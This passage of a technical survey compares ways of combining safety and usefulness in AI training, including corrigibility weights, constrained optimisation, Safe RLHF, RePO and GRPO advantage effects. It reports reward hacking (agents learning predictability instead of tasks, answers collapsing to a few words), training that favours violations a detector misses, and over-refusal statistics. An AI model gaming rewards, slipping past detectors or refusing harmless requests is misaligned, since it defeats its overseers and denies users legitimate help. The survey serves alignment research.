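*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses spaced weights for a different purpose, to make an agent *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. The paper proposes five values, in order of priority: deferring to a human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. In the simplest version, an assistant can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off, and the best policy is always to wait.

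Nayebi describes the values as "combined lexicographically", but the formula is a sum with weights α₁ to α₅. Besides decreasing in order, the weights must satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₄ > (2B / |c_min|) × α₅.

B is the most the task can be worth, and |c_min| is the smallest irreversible effect that counts. A finite B and a nonzero |c_min| meet the same two conditions that make a finite penalty sufficient, which are a limit on the benefits and a minimum size for the harm. With B = 1, α₅ = 1 and a minimum effect of 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. If the minimum effect is 0.001 instead, α₄ must exceed 2,000. If effects can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight is large enough.

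The proposal also bounds the chance of a failure when an agent learns the values imperfectly. That chance is at most the total error times a constant, which depends on the margin by which the weights meet the three conditions. For the weights above, the constant is about 11, so a total error of 0.01 limits the chance of a failure to about 11%. Larger safety weights reduce the constant, but they also multiply any error in measuring the safety values, so the bound eventually stops improving. Nayebi accepts that accurate measurement is the main remaining problem.

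### When every action carries a slightly different risk

A strict order can also make an agent useless. If every action carries a slightly different risk, no two actions tie on safety, so usefulness never affects the choice. The server agent would refuse to delete year-old logs because of a 0.01% risk, even if the server was about to run out of space. If leaving the server alone also carried some risk, the agent would choose the action with the lowest risk, even if that action did nothing useful and reduced the risk by only a billionth of a percentage point.

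Learning makes the problem worse because two risk estimates from a neural network will almost never be exactly equal. An agent may therefore give up a benefit over an error in the ninth decimal place.

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, call a strict order "too rigid" because it forbids accepting a minimal risk in exchange for a large saving. Shakerinava and colleagues say that a strict order suits only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such goals may be uncommon in practice.

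One reply is that exact ties are common if the rule is narrow enough. A file-deleting agent that is forbidden to touch a particular folder has many actions with no chance of breaking the rule, and it can choose among them by usefulness. This works for rules about the agent's own actions, but not for rules about the consequences of those actions, such as never causing data loss.

Another reply is to use a finite penalty. If the usefulness figures in the table are treated as averages, each action's score is its usefulness minus the penalty times its risk. Deleting the old logs then scores best for any penalty between about 15 and 6,000. With a smaller penalty the agent deletes all the temporary files, and with a larger one it does nothing. The designer does not need a precise penalty in this case, but has to accept that some risk is worth taking.

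### Slack

Wray and colleagues keep the order but allow some *slack*, which is how far a policy may fall short of the best possible result on an important goal to do better on a less important one. They tested this on road maps of ten cities with a car that can drive itself only on larger roads. When the driver is alert, the car minimises travel time first, with 10 seconds of slack to favour roads where it can drive itself. When the driver is tired, it minimises manual driving first. In their Boston example, the car took a direct route for an alert driver and a longer, self-driving route for a tired one.

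On an ordinary processor, the computation took more than twice as long as with a weighted sum in seven of the ten cities. In the three that needed the most computing, it took only about 10% longer. For New York, it took about 16,200 seconds instead of 14,500. Wray and colleagues also prove that their method finds some policies that no fixed weights can reproduce. But their example reverses the order of the goals from one state to another, so it does not show that weights fail when safety always comes first.

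Their method guarantees that the total loss stays within a slack of D by allowing each decision to lose at most (1 − γ) × D. With γ = 0.99 and a total slack of 0.1 percentage points of risk, each decision may add only 0.001 points. The server agent would again refuse to delete the old logs, so the original objection returns. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that slack values small enough for the guarantee are generally too tight to express what users want. Designers can allow more loss at each step, but then they lose the guarantee.

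Slack can also make choices depend on options that the agent does not take. Suppose the slack is 0.1 percentage points and there are three plans:

| Plan | Risk | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 0 |
| Small clean-up | 0.08% | 1 |
| Large clean-up | 0.16% | 2 |

When all three plans are available, the large clean-up is too risky compared with doing nothing, so the agent chooses the small one. If doing nothing is no longer possible, the small clean-up becomes the safest plan, with a risk of 0.08%, and the large clean-up falls within the slack. The agent then switches to the large one, which doubles the risk.

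### Thresholds

A *threshold* is a fixed level beyond which further improvement does not count, like the amount of food the donkey needs. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, a driver who must arrive within 30 minutes has a threshold, while one who may arrive up to 20% later than the fastest route allows has slack. For safety, the designer could treat every risk below 0.1% as equal. The server agent would then delete the old logs, and adding or removing other plans would not change how any two plans compare.

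The designer has to choose the threshold without knowing what level of risk is achievable. If every plan exceeds the threshold, the agent returns to the strict order and minimises risk. The threshold also has to cover the right period, because an agent that runs a million tasks with a 0.1% risk on each can be expected to commit 1,000 violations.

Below the threshold, the agent has no incentive to reduce risk, so it will accept a risk of 0.09% instead of zero for a trivial benefit. A finite penalty avoids this problem because the acceptable risk shrinks with the benefit. With a penalty of 999, the agent will accept a risk of up to 0.1% for a benefit of 1, but only about 0.001% for a benefit of 0.01. A designer can combine the two by setting a threshold as the upper limit on risk and applying a finite penalty to any risk below it.

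Policies that must meet a threshold are also hard to learn. Ordinary Q-learning relies on the best action depending only on the current state. With a threshold on the whole task, the best action also depends on how much risk the agent has already taken. If the limit is 0.1% and an earlier step used 0.08%, only about 0.02% is left, but an algorithm that counts only future risk would allow the full 0.1% again. Tercan and Prabhu found that Q-learning with thresholds performed very poorly in most cases, and the agent sometimes never reached its goal.

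Their alternative adjusts the policy directly. At each training step, it improves the most important goal that is still below its threshold, and it changes the direction of the step to protect the goals that have already reached their thresholds. The method worked on problems where Q-learning with thresholds had failed.

Tercan and Prabhu also point out that when a policy can meet every threshold at once, the order of the goals doesn't affect which policy is best. The task is then the ordinary constrained problem of maximizing benefit while keeping each kind of harm within its limit.

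## Limits on average harm and limits on every output

A designer can also keep harm out of the reward altogether. The designer scores harm as a separate *cost*, sets a limit on it, and looks for the policy that earns the most reward within the limit. The standard framework for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions and rewards, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit b. The best policy is the one that

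maximises the expected return, subject to: expected total cost ≤ b.

For the server agent, the cost could be 1 for destroying needed records and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability that the agent destroys needed records, so a limit of 0.001 keeps that probability to at most 0.1%.

### A penalty weight that training adjusts

Training algorithms usually handle the limit by turning the problem back into a sum. They multiply the cost by a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which is never negative, and maximise

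expected return − λ × (expected cost − b).

Since λ × b is the same for every policy, the policy with the highest total is the one with the highest return minus λ times the cost. The multiplier is therefore a penalty weight. The designer chooses the limit, and the algorithm finds the weight by raising λ while the cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below.

The server agent could delete all temporary files (usefulness 0.9, risk 2%), delete only old logs (usefulness 0.6, risk 0.01%) or do nothing. When the multiplier λ is below about 15.1, deleting all the temporary files scores best. Its risk exceeds the 0.1% limit, so λ rises. Above about 15.1, deleting only old logs scores best, the risk drops well below the limit, and λ falls again. λ therefore stays near 15.1, where the two options tie. The best policy within the limit deletes all the temporary files about 4.5% of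 the time and only old logs the rest of the time, which brings the average risk to 0.1%.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows the same pattern in chatbots. Its method samples several responses and picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. The average cost exceeded the limit when λ was below a certain value, and raising λ past that value met the limit but made the responses less helpful than they needed to be.

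### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues applied this method to language models in Safe RLHF. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate *cost model* on judgements of harm. People also labelled each response as safe or harmful, and training pushed the costs of harmful responses above 0 and the costs of safe ones below 0.

These labels give the cost a meaningful zero. With them, the first cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or harmful, while a version trained only on comparisons correctly classified 55.4%.

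The researchers first wrote the goal as a cost of at most 0 for every response. They judged this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead. They update the multiplier with

ln(new λ) = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit),

where α sets the speed of adjustment. With λ = 1 and α = 0.01, the values at the start of their first round, an average cost 2 points above the limit raises λ to about 1.02. An average 2 points below lowers it to about 0.98.

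At any moment, the model is still learning from a sum, and that sum can rank an unsafe output above a safe one. In the earlier example with raw reward-model scores, the polished unsafe answer scored 6 and the curt refusal −2. Suppose their costs are 3 and −3. With λ = 2, the totals are 0 and 4, so the refusal scores higher. With λ = 1, they are 3 and 1, so the unsafe answer scores higher. If the average cost drops below the limit, λ falls, and this inversion can return.

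Safe RLHF still made its model much safer. Over three rounds of training, the share of responses that people labelled harmful fell from 53.1% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.5%. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. Each round used new human judgements, and the last two added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model, so the multiplier accounts for only part of the improvement.

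Dai's group compared the adjusted multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better but still fell short of the adjusted multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value would define the same goal, so the multiplier's advantage probably comes from finding a good weight and changing it as the model improves. The group tested no weights between 2 and 5, where a better fixed weight might lie.

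### Safe answers that pay for harmful ones

Suppose the limit on the average harm score is 0, and a chatbot's answers to two prompts score −3 and +3. The average is 0, so the chatbot meets the limit even though its second answer is harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation".

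A stricter limit makes it harder for safe answers to offset harmful ones, but does not prevent it. Dai and colleagues lowered the limit to −3 in their second and third rounds, but two answers with costs of −9 and +3 would still pass because they average −3. In principle, nearly every answer can be harmful while the average stays within the limit. If 99% of answers cost 0.1 and the other 1% cost −10, the average is just below 0, which meets a limit of 0.

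The credit for very low costs is hard to justify, because an answer at −10 may be no safer in practice than one at −3. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that when Safe RLHF's cost model compares two harmless answers, it has to give one of them a higher cost. Differences among negative costs may therefore reflect little more than which harmless answer people judged safer, but the average still counts them in full.

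If costs can't be negative, safe answers can't offset harmful ones, but an average limit above 0 still allows serious failures. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove that whenever α × τ is less than μ, a share α of cases can have costs above τ while the average stays at or below μ. With an average limit of 0.1, for example, 9% of answers could have costs above 1.

### Counting only the harm

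Peng and colleagues' repair, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). Costs of −3 and +3 become 0 and 3, which average 1.5, so the safe answer no longer offsets the harmful one. The average of these corrected costs is 0 only if no answer has a positive cost, so a limit of 0 on the average is also a limit on every answer.

The algorithm uses cost to divide each batch of answers into safe and harmful ones. It trains on the safe answers to maximize helpfulness alone, and on the harmful ones to maximize helpfulness minus λ times cost. After each batch, λ rises in proportion to the average corrected cost and never falls, because safe answers can't make that average negative.

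In one experiment, the starting model already met the average limit, although nearly half its answers were harmful. Training with the average limit did not make it any safer, while training with RePO reduced the number of harmful answers. The researchers then compared complete training runs on two models. They used a cost model to score answers on one set of prompts and GPT-4 to judge safety on another:

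| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.2 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.9 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning | 7.5 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.4 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF rows show that a low average cost doesn't rule out frequent harmful answers. On Llama3.2-3B, the average cost was almost 7 points below 0, yet 23% of answers were harmful. RePO did better on both models and slightly raised the helpfulness score, which Safe RLHF lowered. Some of RePO's advantage may come from penalizing harm more heavily, since its penalty weight can only grow. The cost model in the table also supplied the costs during training, so the GPT-4 column is the more independent check.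 By that measure, more than a quarter of RePO's answers were still unsafe.

The guarantee for every answer also depends on an unlimited penalty. Peng and colleagues prove that their formula is equivalent to a limit on each answer, but the proof lets the penalty weight λ grow without bound, whereas the training algorithm caps it. If the cap were 10, an unsafe answer with a harm score of 0.1 would lose only 1 point, so it would outscore a safe answer that was 2 points less helpful.

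### Limits for each training example

More recent work applies limits to individual examples during supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce given answers. Entesari and Fazlyab want to stop a model from losing its safety training when it learns a new task. For each prompt in a safety dataset, they measure how far the log-probability of the safe answer has dropped since fine-tuning began. They allow this drop, Δ, to exceed a threshold τ for at most a share α of the examples.

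A simple count of failures gives the algorithm no direction for improvement, because the count stays the same until an example crosses the line. The researchers therefore replace it with the average of

max(1 + β × (Δ − τ), 0),

which is never smaller than the share of failures. Their main experiments use τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.05. With those numbers the formula reduces to max(10Δ, 0), so the rule limits the average positive drop to 0.005. This is RePO's correction with a small allowance. It keeps the share of examples with a drop above 0.1 to at most 5%, but a single example in a set of 5,000 could still drop by 25, which would make its safe answer practically impossible.

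At each step, Entesari and Fazlyab's algorithm makes the smallest change to the training update that should keep the model within the limit, rather than using a slowly changing multiplier. They tested it on three models with fine-tuning data that was half harmful, and they report that it consistently outperformed existing defences.

In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) give each training example its own limit and multiplier. In their safety task, the probability of a refusal must be above one threshold on every unsafe prompt and below another on every safe prompt. If the model keeps answering one unsafe prompt, only that prompt's multiplier rises, and good behaviour on other prompts can't offset the failure. The second threshold limits over-refusal in the same way.

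Some of these limits may be impossible to meet, perhaps because an example has the wrong label. The method can therefore loosen individual limits, with a penalty that grows with the square of the amount loosened, so many small exceptions are penalized less than one large exception of the same total size. Hounie and colleagues report fewer severe violations with little loss of performance.

Both methods control the probability of particular answers to the prompts in a dataset. Limiting harm in everything a model might write is much harder. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), this is why earlier work limited average harm instead.

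*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with a reference model's. The new model may not exceed any given cost more often than the reference model does. Under this rule, extra-safe answers can't make up for additional harmful ones. But if 5% of the reference model's answers are harmful, 5% of the new model's can be too.

### A safety budget for each episode

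Agents that take many steps need a limit on each whole episode. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the agent a budget, d, for the total cost of an episode and include the remaining amount, z, in what the agent observes. Without discounting, z starts at d and falls by the cost of each step. The reward is then

the task reward, while z is at least 0,

−n, at every step after z falls below 0,

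where n is a large number. (For a chatbot that gives one answer with a budget of 0, this is a gate.)

In the problem from the previous section, the best action depended on how much of an allowance the agent had already used. Showing the agent its remaining budget solves this. When the researchers hid the budget in a double-pendulum task, the agent became overcautious, left much of the budget unused and performed far worse.

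The guarantee applies when n is infinite. If some policy then has a finite expected total, the best policy stays within the budget with probability 1 and earns the most reward of all policies that do. If every policy has any chance of exceeding the budget, they all score minus infinity and the rule can't be used to rank them.

Training needs a finite n, so the rule becomes an ordinary large penalty again, and a policy that occasionally exceeds the budget may score best. Sootla and colleagues prove that as n grows, the value of the best policy approaches its value in the infinite case. In practice, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more, probably because such large numbers disrupted the calculations.

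On a simpler pendulum task, the researchers added the budget to three standard algorithms and tested each on 100 episodes from each of five training runs. Every episode stayed within budget, while methods that limited the average cost sometimes exceeded it. Five hundred episodes without a violation are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.6%. In a harder robot navigation task, a few episodes exceeded the budget. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

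On the double pendulum, two methods with average limits offset high-cost episodes with low-cost ones. They learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and to be careful from others. Their average cost met the limit, but the cost of individual episodes varied widely.

### How a limit differs from a strict order

A designer who uses a constraint has to choose its limit, and all policies within that limit count as equally safe. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can reach its target through an unsafe region or around it. If the limit allows some time in the region, the agent takes the shortcut. With a limit of 0, it goes around, as it would under a lexicographic order. If no policy can reach zero risk, the constrained problem with a limit of 0 has no solution, but a lexicographic order still selects the policy with the lowest risk.

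A lexicographic agent's best policy can be a fixed rule with no randomness, but a constrained agent's best policy may have to randomise, as the server agent's did when it deleted all the temporary files 4.5% of the time. Shakerinava and colleagues trace this difference to the axioms of expected utility. A strict order violates only continuity, but a constraint also violates independence, the axiom that mixing each of two options with the same third option doesn't change which is better.

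With a risk limit of 0.1%, the server agent does better to delete the old logs than all the temporary files, because deleting the temporary files carries a 2% risk. Now suppose that either plan goes ahead only one time in 25, and otherwise the agent does nothing. The risk of the temporary-files plan falls to 0.08%, which is within the limit, and its average usefulness is 0.036, compared with 0.024 for the old logs. Deleting the temporary files is now the better plan, even though the designer changed both plans in the same way.

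The best constrained policy can also depend on how often the agent starts in each state. Suppose half the agent's jobs move to a test server where deletions are harmless. The average risk over all jobs must still be at most 0.1%, so the risk on the live server can now be as high as 0.2%. The best policy on the live server then deletes all the temporary files about 9.5% of the time instead of 4.5%, although nothing about that server has changed.

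## What training does to the ordering

Training on a reward that ranks every safe output above every violation can still produce a model that commits violations. One reason is that training algorithms usually convert each score into an *advantage*, a number whose sign decides whether training makes an output more or less likely. This conversion can shrink the gaps between scores or give a violation a positive advantage. The starting model's tendencies and mistakes in detecting violations can also weaken the effect of a correct ordering.

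### Scores relative to a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common training algorithm for language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, typically between 4 and 16, and the algorithm computes

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores are spread.

Suppose a model gives four unsafe answers to a dangerous prompt, and they score −10, −10, −10 and −8. The mean is −9.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the last answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Training therefore makes the last answer more likely, although it is a violation. (Some implementations use a slightly different standard deviation, which changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs.)

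This can do harm, depending on where the 2 extra points came from. The model at least becomes less dangerous if they reflect a milder violation, but if they came from tidy formatting, it only learns to format violations better. The effect disappears when the group includes a safe answer. With scores of −10, −10, −8 and 0, only the safe answer gets a positive advantage.

A very large penalty causes a different problem. In the next table, three safe answers score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and the fourth answer is a violation.

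| Answer | Advantage if the violation scores −1 | Advantage if the violation scores −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.582 |
| Safe, 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.577 |
| Safe, 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.573 |
| Violation | −1.70 | −1.73 |

The larger penalty hardly changes the violation's advantage, but it almost erases the differences between the safe answers' advantages, so the model learns almost nothing from this group about which safe answer is best. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains models to turn written music into programs, gives the general reason: the reward term that varies most can dominate both the total reward and the advantage.

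This also affects constrained training, where the algorithm adjusts the penalty weight during training. Girgis and de Schaetzen (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that changing the weight on one constraint also changes the relative influence of the task reward and the other constraints, because they all share one denominator. Their version of GRPO removes this coupling and stayed within its limits more consistently on a grid task, a driving benchmark and mathematics problems.

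The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so some safe answers get negative advantages even when every answer is safe. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes this happening to correct answers that are longer than average. It tunes its length penalty so that a top-scoring answer of average length normally keeps an advantage of at least zero. Similarly, training could make a plain refusal of a dangerous prompt less likely because the other answers in its group were safe and more helpful.

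### Small bonuses at full strength

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows why shrinking a bonus may not reduce the damage it does. Suppose every attempt in a group fails and scores C + λs, where C is the same for all of them, s is the bonus before weighting and λ is its weight. Each score differs from the mean by λ × (s − average s), and the standard deviation is λ × (standard deviation of s). The advantage is the difference divided by the standard deviation, so λ cancels. Shrinking the bonus from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore leaves the advantages unchanged, as long as no other term varies much.

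Wang tested this on agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Success earned 10 points. A bonus for better predictions of the next observation could add at most 0.1 over an episode, too little to lift a failure above a success. Yet at weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the success rate ended at 1% or below while the predictions became almost perfect. The agents had learned to behave predictably without completing the tasks. The limit on the total bonus didn't prevent this because this version of GRPO compared individual steps, not whole episodes. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents did as well as those trained without the bonus.

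*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) reports a similar collapse in mathematics. A correct answer earned 1 point, and every answer lost up to 0.3 for length. Correct answers scored at least 0.7 and wrong ones at most 0, so the two were fully separated. The model's accuracy began at about 71.5%. After 40 training steps, it averaged 8.0% over four runs, and answers had shrunk to a few words at most. When every answer to a problem is wrong, the shortest one can get as large an advantage as a correct answer would get in a group with both correct and wrong answers.

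Discarding every group whose answers were all right or all wrong kept accuracy at 75.4%. Discarding groups with identical total scores did not help, because answers in nearly all the all-wrong groups differed in length and therefore in total score, so the filter kept those groups. The successful filter also removed all-right groups, where the division magnifies differences in length too. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the collapse came from the all-wrong groups alone.

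These failures were wrong answers and unfinished tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to unsafe answers. If every violation scores −10 and a format bonus adds up to 0.1, the bonus determines which violation training reinforces.

Removing the division is one remedy. In single runs, it kept Yu's small model at 71.8% accuracy without any filter. A larger model on harder problems reached 67.5%, compared with 0% under ordinary GRPO. But the same change failed in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to call software tools, with up to 3 points for correctness and 1 for format. With ordinary GRPO, 76.3% of outputs had the right format. Without the division, none did, perhaps because the smaller format reward no longer had enough influence.

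### Groups without a safe answer

A designer can keep bonuses from making some violations score higher than others by giving every violation the same score. If every answer in a group is unsafe, the advantages are then all zero, and the model learns nothing from comparing the answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained reasoning models with a reward based only on whether an answer was safe. In half of their eight-answer groups, every answer was unsafe.

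If the model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both safe and unsafe ones is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With eight answers, this is 99% when p is one half, 34% when p is 5% and 8% when p is 1%. The model therefore learns least from the prompts on which it most needs correction. Sampling 64 answers raises the 8% to 47% but takes eight times as much compute for sampling.

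Other parts of the training objective still act on an all-unsafe group. Some versions of GRPO include an *entropy bonus*, which rewards variety in the model's outputs. Chen and colleagues prove that when scores are tied, this bonus spreads probability across the unsafe answers, while the KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. If the two terms have equal weight and the model starts with two unsafe answers at 90% and 10%, the best policy gives them 75% and 25%. In their experiments, unsafe answers to difficult prompts became more varied but stayed frequent.

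One solution is to combine GRPO with training on a written safe answer to each harmful prompt. In tests on Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, this raised the share of safe answers sampled during training from 24% to 50%. The average error rate across four tests, three measuring harmful answers and one measuring needless refusals, fell from 5.2% to 2.4%. The written answers came from ThinkSafe, an earlier supervised method that reached 4.5% on the same measure, so good examples may explain much of the gain.

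### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues designed GDPO because GRPO can give different combinations of rewards the same advantages. In a group of two outputs, total scores of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 2, even though the output that scored 2 met two goals and the one that scored 1 met only one. GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation, adds the results and then rescales the sums across the whole batch.

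Normalisation protects small rewards, but it also removes the effect of a penalty's size. Suppose one answer in four is a violation and scores −P, while the others score 0. After normalisation, the violation gets −1.73 and each safe answer gets 0.58, whether P is 1.6 or 1,000.

In the chatbot example, suppose a group contains the safe partial answer, two curt refusals and the polished unsafe answer. Helpfulness, format and length are separate rewards. The GDPO columns show the advantages before the final rescaling, which doesn't change their order.

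| Answer | GRPO, P = 1.6 | GDPO, any P | GDPO, bonuses only for safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe partial answer | 1.73 | 3.05 | 5.77 |
| Each curt refusal | −0.51 | −2.37 | −1.15 |
| Polished unsafe answer | −0.71 | 1.68 | −3.46 |

GDPO makes the unsafe answer more likely and the refusals less likely. Format and length were minor bonuses in the original sum, but after normalisation each has about as much influence as safety.

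A designer can restore the order with weights, but GDPO must apply them after normalisation. In this group, the safety term needs a weight above about 2.75. For K bonus terms and G answers, any safety weight above K × √(G / 2) is enough. Two answers can differ by at most √(2G) on each normalised bonus, while a safe answer and a violation always differ by at least 2 on a normalised yes-or-no safety score. With three bonuses and eight answers, any weight above 6 is enough. The bound holds even when a bonus comes from a reward model whose raw scores have no limit.

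When one goal is much easier to achieve than another, Liu's group recommends a gate that counts the easier reward only if the more important one reaches a threshold. The table's last column applies this gate to safety by giving bonuses only to safe answers. If the bonuses can't be negative, a violation never scores higher than a safe answer on any bonus and always scores lower on the safety term. The order is therefore correct in every mixed group without adjusting the weights.

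The experiments with this rule used math problems, where keeping answers short was easier than getting them right. Reducing the weight on a reward for short answers from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often a model exceeded the length limit. Giving that reward only for correct answers had a much larger effect and, as intended, shifted priority toward correctness. On AIME, a set of competition problems, accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

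The evidence on safety itself is mixed. On Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues measured an average error of 16.1% with GDPO and 15.5% with ordinary GRPO. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), another GRPO variant, had an error of 16.5% in the same test. None of these methods can get a safety signal from a group of equally unsafe answers.

GDPO did better than GRPO in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026). Song, Wu and colleagues trained an assistant to talk with simulated dementia patients, and 7.6% of its test conversations contained a serious safety violation with GDPO, compared with 11.5% with GRPO. They then added a veto after normalisation that sets the advantage of any conversation with a violation to −λ, regardless of everything else, and leaves the other advantages unchanged. So when every conversation in a group is unsafe, they all get a negative advantage instead of zero.

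Adding only the veto to GDPO reduced violations to 2.8%, while the caregiving quality score fell from 0.74 to 0.72. The full method also scored each turn of the conversation and ranked rewards instead of dividing them by their spread. It reached 2.1% violations and a quality score of 0.82. Song and colleagues state that every violation gets a lower advantage than every clean conversation in its group. This is true only if λ is greater than 5, because their formula adds five terms between −1 and 1, so a clean conversation's advantage can be as low as −5.

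### Habits of the starting model

Even with no rescaling, a correct order may not be enough, because the KL penalty pulls the policy towards the starting model. Under the formula from the section on sums, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of an unsafe answer against a safe one by

e^(−gap / β),

where the gap is the safe answer's lead in score and β is the weight on the KL penalty. Suppose the starting model gives the unsafe answer nine times as often as the safe one. With a gap of 2 and β = 1, the new odds are 9 × e^−2, or about 1.22 to 1. The best policy still gives the unsafe answer 55% of the time.

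A weaker KL penalty doesn't help much if the gap is small. In the running example, a penalty of 1.6 put the polished unsafe answer at −0.1 and the curt refusal at 0, which is the right order but a gap of only 0.1. If the model can give only these two answers and starts with the same 9-to-1 odds, the best policy at β = 0.1 gives the unsafe answer 77% of the time.

To bring the unsafe share down to a target, the gap must be at least

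β × ln(starting odds / target odds).

For a target of 0.1% at β = 0.1, this is about 0.91. The penalty in the running example would have to be at least 2.41, even though any penalty above 1.5 is enough for separation.

These calculations use raw scores. GRPO applies the KL penalty after computing the advantages, as the formula in *MDP-GRPO* shows, so a larger penalty for unsafe answers may not widen the gap between the advantages of safe and unsafe answers. If all safe answers get one score and all unsafe answers get another, the gap after normalisation is 2 when half the group is unsafe, whatever the size of the penalty. With very large groups, β = 1 and starting odds of 9 to 1 in favour of unsafe answers, training would settle at about 55% unsafe answers even with a penalty of a million.

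Reducing β solves this more reliably than raising the penalty. At β = 0.04, a normalised gap of 2 reduces the odds by a factor of e^50, so the KL penalty hardly matters. The remaining difficulty is sampling a safe answer at all. Another option is to apply the KL penalty only to harmless prompts, as Chen and colleagues do. Training can then change answers to harmful prompts freely while keeping behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

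### Missed violations and false alarms

In all these examples, the reward identifies violations correctly. During training, the reward relies on a *detector* to identify them. The detector may be a classifier, a grader model or a simple rule, and it makes mistakes.

Suppose a refusal earns 0, an undetected violation earns a bonus B, and a detected one earns −P. If the detector catches a fraction d of violations, the average reward for a violation is

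(1 − d) × B − d × P.

The expected reward for a violation is above 0 unless the detection rate d is at least B / (B + P). With B = 1 and P = 10, the detector has to catch more than about 9.1% of violations for refusal to score higher. With B = 1 and P = 1, it has to catch more than half.

A large penalty can therefore make up for a weak detector, but only if the detector has some chance of catching each kind of violation. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of dangerous instructions written in plain prose and none of those written as poems. A dangerous poem then always earns B, however large the penalty. Training against a detector generally favours the violations it misses.

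False alarms set an upper limit on the penalty. Suppose a useful safe answer is worth 1, but the detector wrongly flags it with probability f and gives it −P. As with the indifference probability, refusing then scores higher once f exceeds 1 / (1 + P), which is 9.1% for P = 10 and about 1% for P = 100.

The designer therefore needs a penalty that satisfies both conditions:

B × (1 − d) / d < P < (1 − f) / f.

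Sometimes no value of the penalty P works. If the detector catches 20% of one kind of violation, and an undetected violation earns a reward of 1.5, P must exceed 6. But if the detector also flags 15% of useful safe answers, P must stay below about 5.7. The designer then has to improve the detector, or at least grade violations by severity so that a false alarm on a borderline answer brings a smaller penalty.

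### Refusing harmless requests

Chen and colleagues measured over-refusal with the safe part of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Before training | After ordinary GRPO | With the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
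| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.4% | 25.6% | 0.4% |

The same algorithm caused almost no over-refusal in one model and a great deal in another. The comparison doesn't vary the size of the penalty, so it can't show how much a large penalty contributes to over-refusal. OpenAI's experiment with tenfold weights for Rule-Based Rewards is more direct evidence that larger penalties make models refuse more.

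The full method changes the reward on harmless prompts. Each answer gets the lower of its safety score and the average of its safety, usefulness and honesty scores. A refusal that scores 1 for safety and honesty but 0 for usefulness then earns 0.67 instead of 1. In a test on Qwen3-8B that already included the written safe answers, over-refusal was 14.4% without any special treatment of harmless prompts. It fell to 6.6% with the new reward alone, 7.8% with the KL penalty on harmless prompts alone, and 1.2% with both.

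Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately used imperfect rewards to see what models would exploit. They trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes to answer questions about images and to refuse the risky ones. The simplest reward depended mainly on whether the model refused:

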